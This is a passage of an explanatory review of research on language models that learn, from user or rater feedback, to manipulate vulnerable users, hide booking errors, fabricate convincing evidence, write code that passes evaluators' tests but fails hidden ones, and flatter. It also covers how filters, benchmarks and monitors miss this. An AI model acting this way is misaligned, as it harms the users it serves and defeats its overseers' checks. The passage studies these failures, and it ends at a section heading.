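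Not everyone who asks a therapy chatbot for help wants it to approve of their addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. They told the simulated raters for "gameable" users, for example, that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend, and told the raters for the other users that the user wanted advice against it. The chatbot didn't see these instructions, but it did see notes on each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

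Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a forum post by the same team, reports that reducing the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how badly the model treated them. Ratings from the other 98% did not suppress the tactic across all users early in training. The team suggests that the number of gameable users matters more than their share, much as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training text. If so, a company with millions of users could easily have enough gameable ones for a model to learn the tactic.

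The notes made the task easier, because a description such as "gullible" almost gives the answer away. Williams and colleagues tried several other clues, each time with an even mix of the two kinds of user:

- When the only difference in the notes was a liking for red or for blue, the model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.
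- When the notes were missing and the users' messages differed only slightly, the model struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but had no trouble after two.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to work out the difference from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

The last result shows that a model can still manipulate people who would never reward it for doing so, if it mistakes them for people who would. Williams and colleagues expect the two percentages to depend on how common gameable users are, which makes sense if the model's behavior depends on the score it is likely to get. All these variations used an even mix of gameable and other users, so they don't show whether a model could pick out a 2% minority from faint clues.

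Paid annotators are harder to target than users. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll (2024) argued that any memory or other information about the person giving feedback allows a model to exploit that person's particular weaknesses. The notes that let a chatbot personalise its help would also let it do this.

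### Reasoning that justifies the rewarded answer

Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning on a hidden scratchpad before replying, which it had not done in training. In one example, a user named Pedro has gone three days without methamphetamine, is exhausted, and asks whether a small amount would get him through the week. When the notes described him as over-dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote in the scratchpad that the drug would help him keep his job and that it would avoid mentioning the dangers. When the notes described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the model wrote about the risk of relapse and advised him not to take the drug.

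The scratchpads nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. To see how far this would go, the researchers wrote notes in which thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user. Only one of 20 sampled answers advised against it. Williams and colleagues call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", in which training rewards a conclusion and the model then produces arguments for it. In rare cases, the scratchpad instead described a wish to control the user.

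These scratchpads may not be plans to manipulate. The model's reasoning was shallow and vague until the researchers used what they describe as a very extreme prompt, which told the model to keep asking itself why it wanted what it wanted. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produces its answer. In the case of the doctors, the model's behaviour looks more like a fixed response to a description of a dependent user than a choice of the best means to an end.

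Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used a similar training method on a model of the same size, but let it reason in writing throughout training. One version learned to comply with harmful requests. Others learned to prefer either safe or risky options, or either immediate or delayed rewards. They then instructed each version to do the opposite of what training had rewarded. In all five tasks, the models followed these instructions less as training went on, and their reasoning became more slanted. One model concluded in its reasoning that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to oppose racism.

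The effect also appeared when the models had learned a harmless preference for waiting, so it seems to come from rewarding a fixed conclusion, not from rewarding manipulation in particular. It can still mislead people who rely on a model's reasoning to check it. In some cases, a small monitoring model correctly flagged an answer when given only the answer, but approved it when also given the reasoning.

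### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues expected ordinary precautions to prevent much of this. They first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training, hoping to keep the model from exploring the worst behaviour. The safety data made little difference, even at 75% of the mix.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. In different versions, this filter received a short instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another, they trained the chatbot against the conversations the filter rejected. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere, and the benefits of two versions didn't add up when combined.

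The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, it recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned the behaviour from the conversations that remained. According to the forum post, mildly encouraging replies passed the filter and got better ratings than cautious ones, and the chatbot appears to have extrapolated from this difference to much worse replies. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost all therapy conversations.

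Because the same weights produce every reply, a reward for mild encouragement can also make strong encouragement more likely. A manipulative reply that almost never occurs at first may then become common as training rewards a series of milder ones. Besides removing unacceptable replies, developers would have to check which of two acceptable replies gets the better rating. The team presents this only as a possible lesson.

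In the booking and advice settings, the filter often failed to recognise the harm. The researchers had told it that users of the booking service couldn't see errors and that hiding an error counted as deception. The filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. In Carroll's example, a user wanted tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot replied that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but might never suspect this advice. Carroll compares the process to a game of whack-a-mole, because hiding the error still earns better ratings and training finds another way to do it.

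### What the benchmarks missed

Standard tests before release may miss such a model. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for instance, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests a wrong one. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the model's scores matched its scores before training.

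Safety data made the tests even less useful. It improved the therapy model's scores but left its harmful behaviour mostly in place, so a developer relying on the tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The model trained to give advice on risky actions also became less sycophantic on the benchmark as its actual advice got worse.

These tests lack the notes and messages that trigger the behaviour. A reader of the forum post suggested including a gameable user's notes, and the team replied that this would probably reveal some but not all of the harmful behaviour. Outside evaluators would find this hard, because they usually don't know which kinds of user appeared in the model's training.

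### More models and another algorithm

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted the therapy, advice and political settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Half of the users in each setting were gameable. The researchers measured how much more strongly a model encouraged harmful behaviour, or took the user's political side, with gameable users than with the others. Exploitation appeared again. Larger models tended to exploit gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) but more in the advice and political settings (+0.81 and +0.72).

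To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Giving the chatbot the role of a therapist alone removed the link between model size and exploitation. The relationship came close to the one in therapy only after the researchers also added explicit notes about vulnerable users and removed differences in writing style. Larger models apparently respond more cautiously when told plainly that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a message that only sounds eager for approval. Chatbots are seldom told that a real user is vulnerable, so the advice setting may be the better guide to how they ordinarily behave.

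Two models with 7 billion weights and no safety training exploited the therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so model size itself did not protect those users. Safety training helps by making harmful replies too rare for the algorithm to reinforce often.

How much this helps may depend on the algorithm. Eshuijs and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to compare five replies to the same message. Williams and colleagues used KTO and picked the best ten of 160 conversations with different users, so a single rare harmful reply could enter training if it was rated highly enough. This difference might explain why the larger models were more resistant in therapy, but no experiment has compared the two algorithms on the same models.

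A model's behaviour at the start of training was a poor predictor of what it would learn. Three versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights, all began therapy training treating gameable users no worse than other users. The 4-billion version stayed that way for the first half of the run, then changed quickly and ended up worse than the two smaller versions. The policy gradient also predicts a slow start followed by a rapid rise for a rare reply that scores well.

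Of seven kinds of safety benchmark, only sycophancy scores taken before training clearly predicted exploitation. In the advice setting, models that had scored as less sycophantic later exploited gameable users less, but this did not hold reliably in therapy. A sycophancy test may therefore help predict how a model will respond to training on user ratings, even if it fails to detect the exploitation after training.

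All of these models are small by late-2026 standards, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to the largest ones. The results don't support a simple forecast that scale will solve the problem or make it worse.

### Competing for an audience

The raters in these experiments had instructions to reward something harmful, or at least to dislike honest news about an error. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave their simulated raters no such instructions. They asked models to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles, and instructed them to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members based on short character sketches, many of them apparently from films, such as Dorothy from Kansas, who loves her dog Toto. Each audience member read two competing messages and chose a product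 to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever message most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning it had written before that message. In what El and Zou call text feedback, it also learned to predict the comments that audience members made about both messages. The training loss was

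L = −log π(m* | a) − λ Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

where a is the product, candidate or article, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, m* is the preferred one, and tᵢ is the comment of audience member i. A lower loss means that the model gives more probability to the winning message and to the comments. The researchers set λ to 1, and rejection fine-tuning is the same formula without the second term.

Training made the messages modestly more successful. Qwen with text feedback beat its untrained version in 57.5% of direct contests on social media, and Llama beat its untrained version in 55.9% of those in sales. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales. El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for several kinds of undesirable content in messages about 1,024 products, candidates or articles that the models had not seen in training. The table gives the share of messages containing each kind, with the relative change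 in brackets.

| Content | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
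| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, corresponds to an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In the sales task, Qwen's 57.1% rise in misrepresentation amounts to five or six extra pitches, with no real gain in sales. Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both training methods, although its posts became more popular. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning,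 Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

The categories are also broader than their names suggest. A message counts as disinformation if it contains any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. A publisher should worry about this error, but it isn't obviously manipulation. Misrepresentation is closer to manipulation, as when a model told shoppers that a watch case was made of silicone although the product description didn't say so.

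El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The messages again became more successful, and populism and misrepresentation rose on average. The average change in election disinformation was zero, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The audience therefore affects what a model learns from competition, even when the task and the starting model stay the same.

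They also tested the sales pitches on people. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), participants preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback to one from the untrained model. The rate in the simulation was similar, at 55.9%. This is the best evidence in these experiments that success with simulated raters can carry over to real ones. However, the statistical test treated every choice as independent, although the 925 choices came from just 38 people, so the p-value of 0.00016 overstates the certainty of the result.

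The human test doesn't show that people reward deception. It used 49 products, and at the 2.6% rate measured in the simulation, only about one of the trained model's pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. Participants must have preferred most of the winning pitches for other reasons, perhaps because they were livelier or clearer. Misrepresentation could be a side effect of a more enthusiastic style, in which case training might increase it even if no false claim won a sale. El and Zou point out that real users can use outside knowledge and punish invented facts, which might reduce the effect.

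### How far to trust a simulated rater

Williams and colleagues built the weakness into the raters. The booking rater's prompt included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." They also told the chatbot in its instructions that the user would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned one. They didn't tell it to lie or to talk people out of their holidays, so it discovered these tactics through training. But the experiments can't show how many real users would reward them.

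Williams and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic for the booking tool always to fail and for harmful actions to lead to happier users. They say they wanted to show what can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it does. Their main defence is the 2% result. Some people do like having their views confirmed, judge advice before its consequences appear, or can't see what a chatbot has done behind the scenes. Even if only a small minority of users reward harmful replies, a model may learn in training to find those users.

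This defence works better for some settings than for others. Like the booking customer, nearly everyone rates a claim before they can check it. The therapy result requires users who give a thumbs up to encouragement of their addiction and who differ from other users in some way the model can detect. Williams and colleagues didn't test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to such advice.

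Training on feedback from real users can also have milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a model to earn more "love" reactions, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to as much as 2.8%, because people tend to send that reaction at the end of a friendly chat.

Eshuijs and colleagues found little agreement between their simulated user's scores and those from a second language model. In the therapy and advice settings, the simulated user gave higher scores to replies that asked questions and lower scores to replies that urged caution or recommended a professional. In the political setting, words such as "however" raised the score, apparently because many replies mentioned the opposing view before explaining why the user was right. Some of the larger models earned better ratings this way without doing any harm.

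Changing the simulated user doesn't necessarily change the outcome. *FIGS* (2026) tested three chatbots, each with three different models playing the user, and each chatbot's rate of sycophancy stayed almost the same. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate, for example, ranged from 38% to 42%. But another kind of failure became much more common when a stronger model played the user. The chatbots were also finished models, and small quirks in a simulated user could matter more during training, because each round of updates builds on them.

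Training with simulated users doesn't always make a chatbot manipulative. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained a therapy chatbot on conversations with simulated patients but rewarded it for clinical skill and safety instead of the patients' satisfaction. Human judges' ratings of its safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The comparison with the other therapy experiments is loose, since the models and measures differ, but it suggests that the harm comes from what the reward favours rather than from training with simulated people.

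Simulation is weakest for longer conversations. Williams and colleagues mostly trained the chatbot on conversations in which it replied once or twice. When they tried up to ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harm. But training had become so unstable that they attribute this result to their method, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The theory about long horizons therefore remains largely untested.

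Simulated users drift away from real ones as a conversation continues. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared chatbots' conversations with people and with simulated users, and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots, while people were less sycophantic than the chatbots. When a person and a chatbot talked, flattery from either one tended to increase flattery from the other. But when a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot became less so in its next reply. Even with a better algorithm, a training run on long simulated conversations could therefore miss a spiral of mutual flattery that would develop with a real user.

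## Experiments with human judges

A model that learns to please a simulated user may learn behavior that doesn't work on real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers from before and after its reinforcement learning were correct, then compared these judgments with the right answers.

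### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward, R*, reflects what the developer wants, in this case a correct answer. The human reward is one person's judgment made under time pressure. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that judgment, usually a reward model. In the refund case, R* would measure whether the customer got a true account, the human reward would be her star rating, and the training reward would be a model that predicts star ratings.

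A model can exploit flaws in its training reward that wouldn't fool anybody, as when a summarisation model scores highly with barely readable text. The model misleads people only if the automatic score can be fooled in the same ways they can, and the behaviour it learned also works on them. Testing this requires an experiment with people.

In the question task, the model received a question about a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests (34 on average).

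For the questions, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B in two separate runs. One run used a task-specific reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For the programs, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly ran two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded DeepSeek-Coder-7B for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This crude score correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

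Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged answers to questions about a passage. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

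| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed.

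Wen and colleagues ruled out less time spent checking and a few gullible evaluators as explanations for the effect. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

The model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the false evidence was more convincing. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote more tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden ones. The program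 written before training passed 58.3% of the hidden tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

A further experiment used true correctness as the training reward. The models gave more correct answers, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused most of the effect.

The model could produce these results without any concept of its evaluators. Training rewarded programs that pass easy tests, and those programs mislead people who rely on such tests. Writing them is closer to a learned tactic than to a goal of influencing anyone.

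### A dispute over the question task

Wen and colleagues described their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this after examining the code. Carroll also worked on the experiments with simulated users described earlier.

The experiment's code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to answer the question in 86% to 89% of cases. The reward model received none of the story. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could do little except make arguments sound better. Even before reinforcement learning, the model chose answer B 88.5% of the time.

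Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original setup, they too saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they removed the full stories and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

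The critics' evidence has gaps too. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Without human evaluators, they couldn't tell whether a model that was right 70% of the time had also become better at defending its wrong answers. They also wrote new prompts that instructed the reward model to distrust any quotation an automatic check had not matched to the story, and few people who rate chatbots have such a check.

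The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier forum version of the criticism, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, since people in a hurry can't check a long article either. They add that they never prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception, and that cutting off long texts is common outside the largest companies. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree. However, as the critics point out, the paper doesn't mention that texts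 were cut off, and most readers would take "standard" to mean that the model was given the text it was asked about.

The measurements on people are still useful evidence, because evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training. But the question task now supports only the narrower claim that rewarding approval makes errors more convincing when neither the model nor the reward model can distinguish true answers from false ones. It no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect by default. The refund chat would be similar if the company never gave the chatbot its refund policy and the customer rated the answer before any money was due.

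### Training a model to persuade

Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour "unintended" if it arises from a reward that developers chose for another purpose, and "intended" if researchers produce it through prompts, training data or rewards designed to elicit it. Experiments on intended behaviour can't show how often misleading behaviour arises by accident, and safeguards tested in them may not work on unintended behaviour. For example, a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately sabotaged. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the programming model that Wen and colleagues had trained.

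Deliberate training is still a useful way to test whether a system can learn anything from a record of past successes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models that argued about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model did.

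The researchers used the results of early conversations to make later ones more persuasive:

1. In the first study, they recorded each participant's opinion before and after the conversation, so every transcript came with a measure of success.
2. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from the text so far, how persuasive the conversation would be. This was the reward model.
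3. In the later studies, the model talking to a participant drafted at least 12 possible replies at each turn.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This method is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of drafts. It leaves the weights of the talking model unchanged, because what is learned from earlier conversations is stored in the reward model. It can still change behaviour a great deal. Suppose one kind of reply makes up 5% of the drafts and always gets the highest score. With 12 drafts, participants would see it in 46% of turns (1 − 0.95¹², the chance that at least one draft is of this kind). With 20 drafts, the figure is 64%.

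Hackenburg and colleagues also varied several other things, so they could estimate each effect separately. The table shows how many points each one added to the change in opinion, on the 100-point scale. For comparison, the average conversation in the experiments changed people's opinions by 9.4 points.

| What changed | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies from open-weight Llama models | +2.32 |
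| Reward model chooses replies from companies' finished models | +0.63 |
| Model imitates the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Prompt asks for facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
| Model or reward model receives information about the participant | +0.43 |

With the reward model, the small Llama-3.1-8B moved people by about 9 points instead of 6, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Finished models gained less, possibly because their drafts are more uniform and leave the reward model less to choose from. Hackenburg and colleagues expect their method to understate what a reward model can do, because theirs chose only among drafts written with the same persuasion strategy.

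The small effect of personalisation is compatible with the experiments on simulated users, in which models learned to treat a vulnerable 2% differently. Hackenburg and colleagues report an average over people who were discussing politics, which could be small even if a few people were much easier to influence. Their experiments also didn't reward a model for finding such people.

Training a model to imitate the best 9,000 or so conversations produced no clear gain, although a company might well try this first. One possible reason is that people sometimes shift their opinions a lot because they were already wavering, and the transcript then contains little worth copying. The reward model, by contrast, learned from weak conversations as well as strong ones. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found almost the opposite. Fine-tuning on persuasive text made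 a model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on preferences added nothing. This experiment was much smaller and was not preregistered. Neither study settles which training method lets a model learn most from past success.

### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Using the reward model with the Llama models lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation of earlier conversations raised it by 4.9 points. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence lowered accuracy more. With this prompt, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. In the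 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

Across the experiments, people were persuaded more when a model made more claims of any kind, by about 0.3 points per claim, and models that made more claims also made more mistakes. Being false doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Selection for persuasion can therefore make false statements more common even if they persuade no better than true ones. Selecting the sales pitches that people preferred in El and Zou's experiment may have had a similar side effect.

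The reward model added about 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model probably also favoured certain kinds of claim or ways of presenting them.

Every model was instructed to persuade, so these experiments show that a system can learn from successful persuasion, but not that it will do so by accident. They also measured changes in opinion, which accurate evidence can cause without manipulation. A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o comes closer to showing accidental learning. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers did nothing to cause this, so OpenAI's own training must account for the difference, but outsiders can't see what changed or whether user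 approval played any part.

### Do people give flattery better ratings?

Neither set of experiments measured people's satisfaction, which is what a star rating usually records. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied satisfaction in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges.

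An earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives the instructions for the live chats. One group's model was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other group's model was instructed to do the opposite. Participants didn't know about these instructions until afterwards.

People who talked with the flattering model rated its replies 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They trusted its competence 8% more and its morality 9% more. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The flattering reply also got higher ratings in the imagined disputes, where the effects on judgement were larger.

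A model can flatter users in language that doesn't sound like praise. Stanford University's (2026) account of the research describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship. Participants called the flattering model objective about as often as they did the critical model, so they had little reason to mark the flattering one down for bias.

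A rough calculation shows how ratings like these could affect training. The difference in quality was 0.46 on a seven-point scale, or about 0.08 if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model starts equally likely to flatter or criticise, and training uses these ratings as the reward. By the formula given earlier, the optimal share of flattering replies is 68% with β at 0.1 and 82% with β at 0.05. Actual training would rescale the scores, so the exact figures mean little, but even a modest average preference can have a large effect once training optimises for it.

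Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, but they suggest that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards flattery. Their survey of 11 models is consistent with this. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and sided with the poster in 51% of disputes where the forum had found the poster in the wrong. But a survey of finished models can't separate the effect of ratings from that of pretraining text or a company's choice of style. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) credits the experiments with showing a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave. Strictly, they show that a model's behaviour affects people's behaviour, because the researchers changed the model's instructions and not its training.

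In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

The lack of a neutral model is a more serious limitation for the ratings. Participants got either approval or disapproval, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of a harsh critic. In the live chats, the critical model had to condemn people in disputes the researchers had chosen for their ambiguity, so it may sometimes have been wrong. Cheng and colleagues say that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. An honest reply that describes some merit on both sides might therefore rate almost as well as flattery, and training on such ratings would then favor flattery much less.

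Ratings also depend on who gives them and how. Each participant in the live chats rated one model's replies to their own problem, much as a customer would, whereas a paid annotator usually compares two replies to someone else's problem. The results from the imagined disputes suggest that even people with no personal stake can rate flattering replies higher. But nobody in these experiments saw the flattering and critical replies side by side, where the difference might have made them suspicious.

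### What a single round leaves out

Experiments with people can test what a simulation has to assume. Williams and colleagues wrote their simulated users' preferences into prompts, but nobody told the evaluators in the programming task to trust tangled code, or told Cheng's participants to enjoy approval. Evaluators in the question task earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, yet their error rates still rose, and a customer rating a refund chat has less reason to be careful than they did.

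Each experiment covers only part of what happens when a company trains a model on its users' feedback. Wen and colleagues trained their models before the main evaluation and didn't use the evaluators' verdicts as a reward. Cheng and colleagues collected ratings without training anything. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to a full cycle, because they used measured successes from one study to shape the replies in the next. But they stopped after that round and didn't train a new reward model on the more persuasive conversations it had produced.

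Over repeated rounds, a reward model trained on old conversations becomes less reliable as the system's replies grow less like the ones in those conversations, so the system might start to earn high scores for replies that no longer work on anybody. Fresh ratings would correct this, but they would also teach the system which of its new tactics work. The simulations with repeated retraining include this learning from fresh ratings, but their raters keep the same weaknesses throughout.

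Real people can change between rounds. A customer who gets her money back after five days will probably not believe the six-week claim next time, and if enough customers find out, the lie will stop getting good ratings. Other tactics might work better with repetition, since people who trust a flattering adviser could accept its next piece of advice more easily. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion from conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month, which suggests that one round can still affect people when the next begins. However, they did not measure whether people had become easier or harder to persuade.

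The timing of the ratings also matters. Cheng and colleagues asked participants immediately after the chat whether they would use the model again, before a friend could react to the missing apology. Someone who later loses the friendship might regret taking the advice, or go back to the chatbot for comfort.

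## Experiments in which a model influences its own training signal

When a company collects preference data for its refund chatbot, the chatbot usually writes the replies that people compare, so people can choose only from what it has written. Suppose its clear, courteous replies tend to include the line about six weeks, while its honest replies tend to be curt. Replies with the misleading line will then keep winning, even if none of the people comparing them wants customers to be told it.

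### What a preference label records

A labeller reads a prompt x and two replies, and marks one as the winner, y_w, and the other as the loser, y_l. Developers usually train the reward model r on these labels by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))], where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability of winning. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply an 88% chance. The loss is low if the reward model gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

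The formula doesn't include the reason a reply was chosen. Suppose a reward model gives a reply *a* points for being clear and *b* points for the misleading mention of six weeks, and that every winner does both and every loser does neither. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−(a+b))), which depends only on the sum of *a* and *b*. If both start at zero, training raises them equally, so half of the winner's lead in score comes from the misleading mention. A pair in which a clear, honest reply beats a clear, misleading one would lower *b*, but the chatbot would first have to write such a pair.

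Expert labellers don't remove this ambiguity. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of replies without knowing where they came from, and surface features explained slightly more of the variation in their votes than safety did. A reward model trained on those votes could learn to reward both.

### A model whose better replies carried a bias

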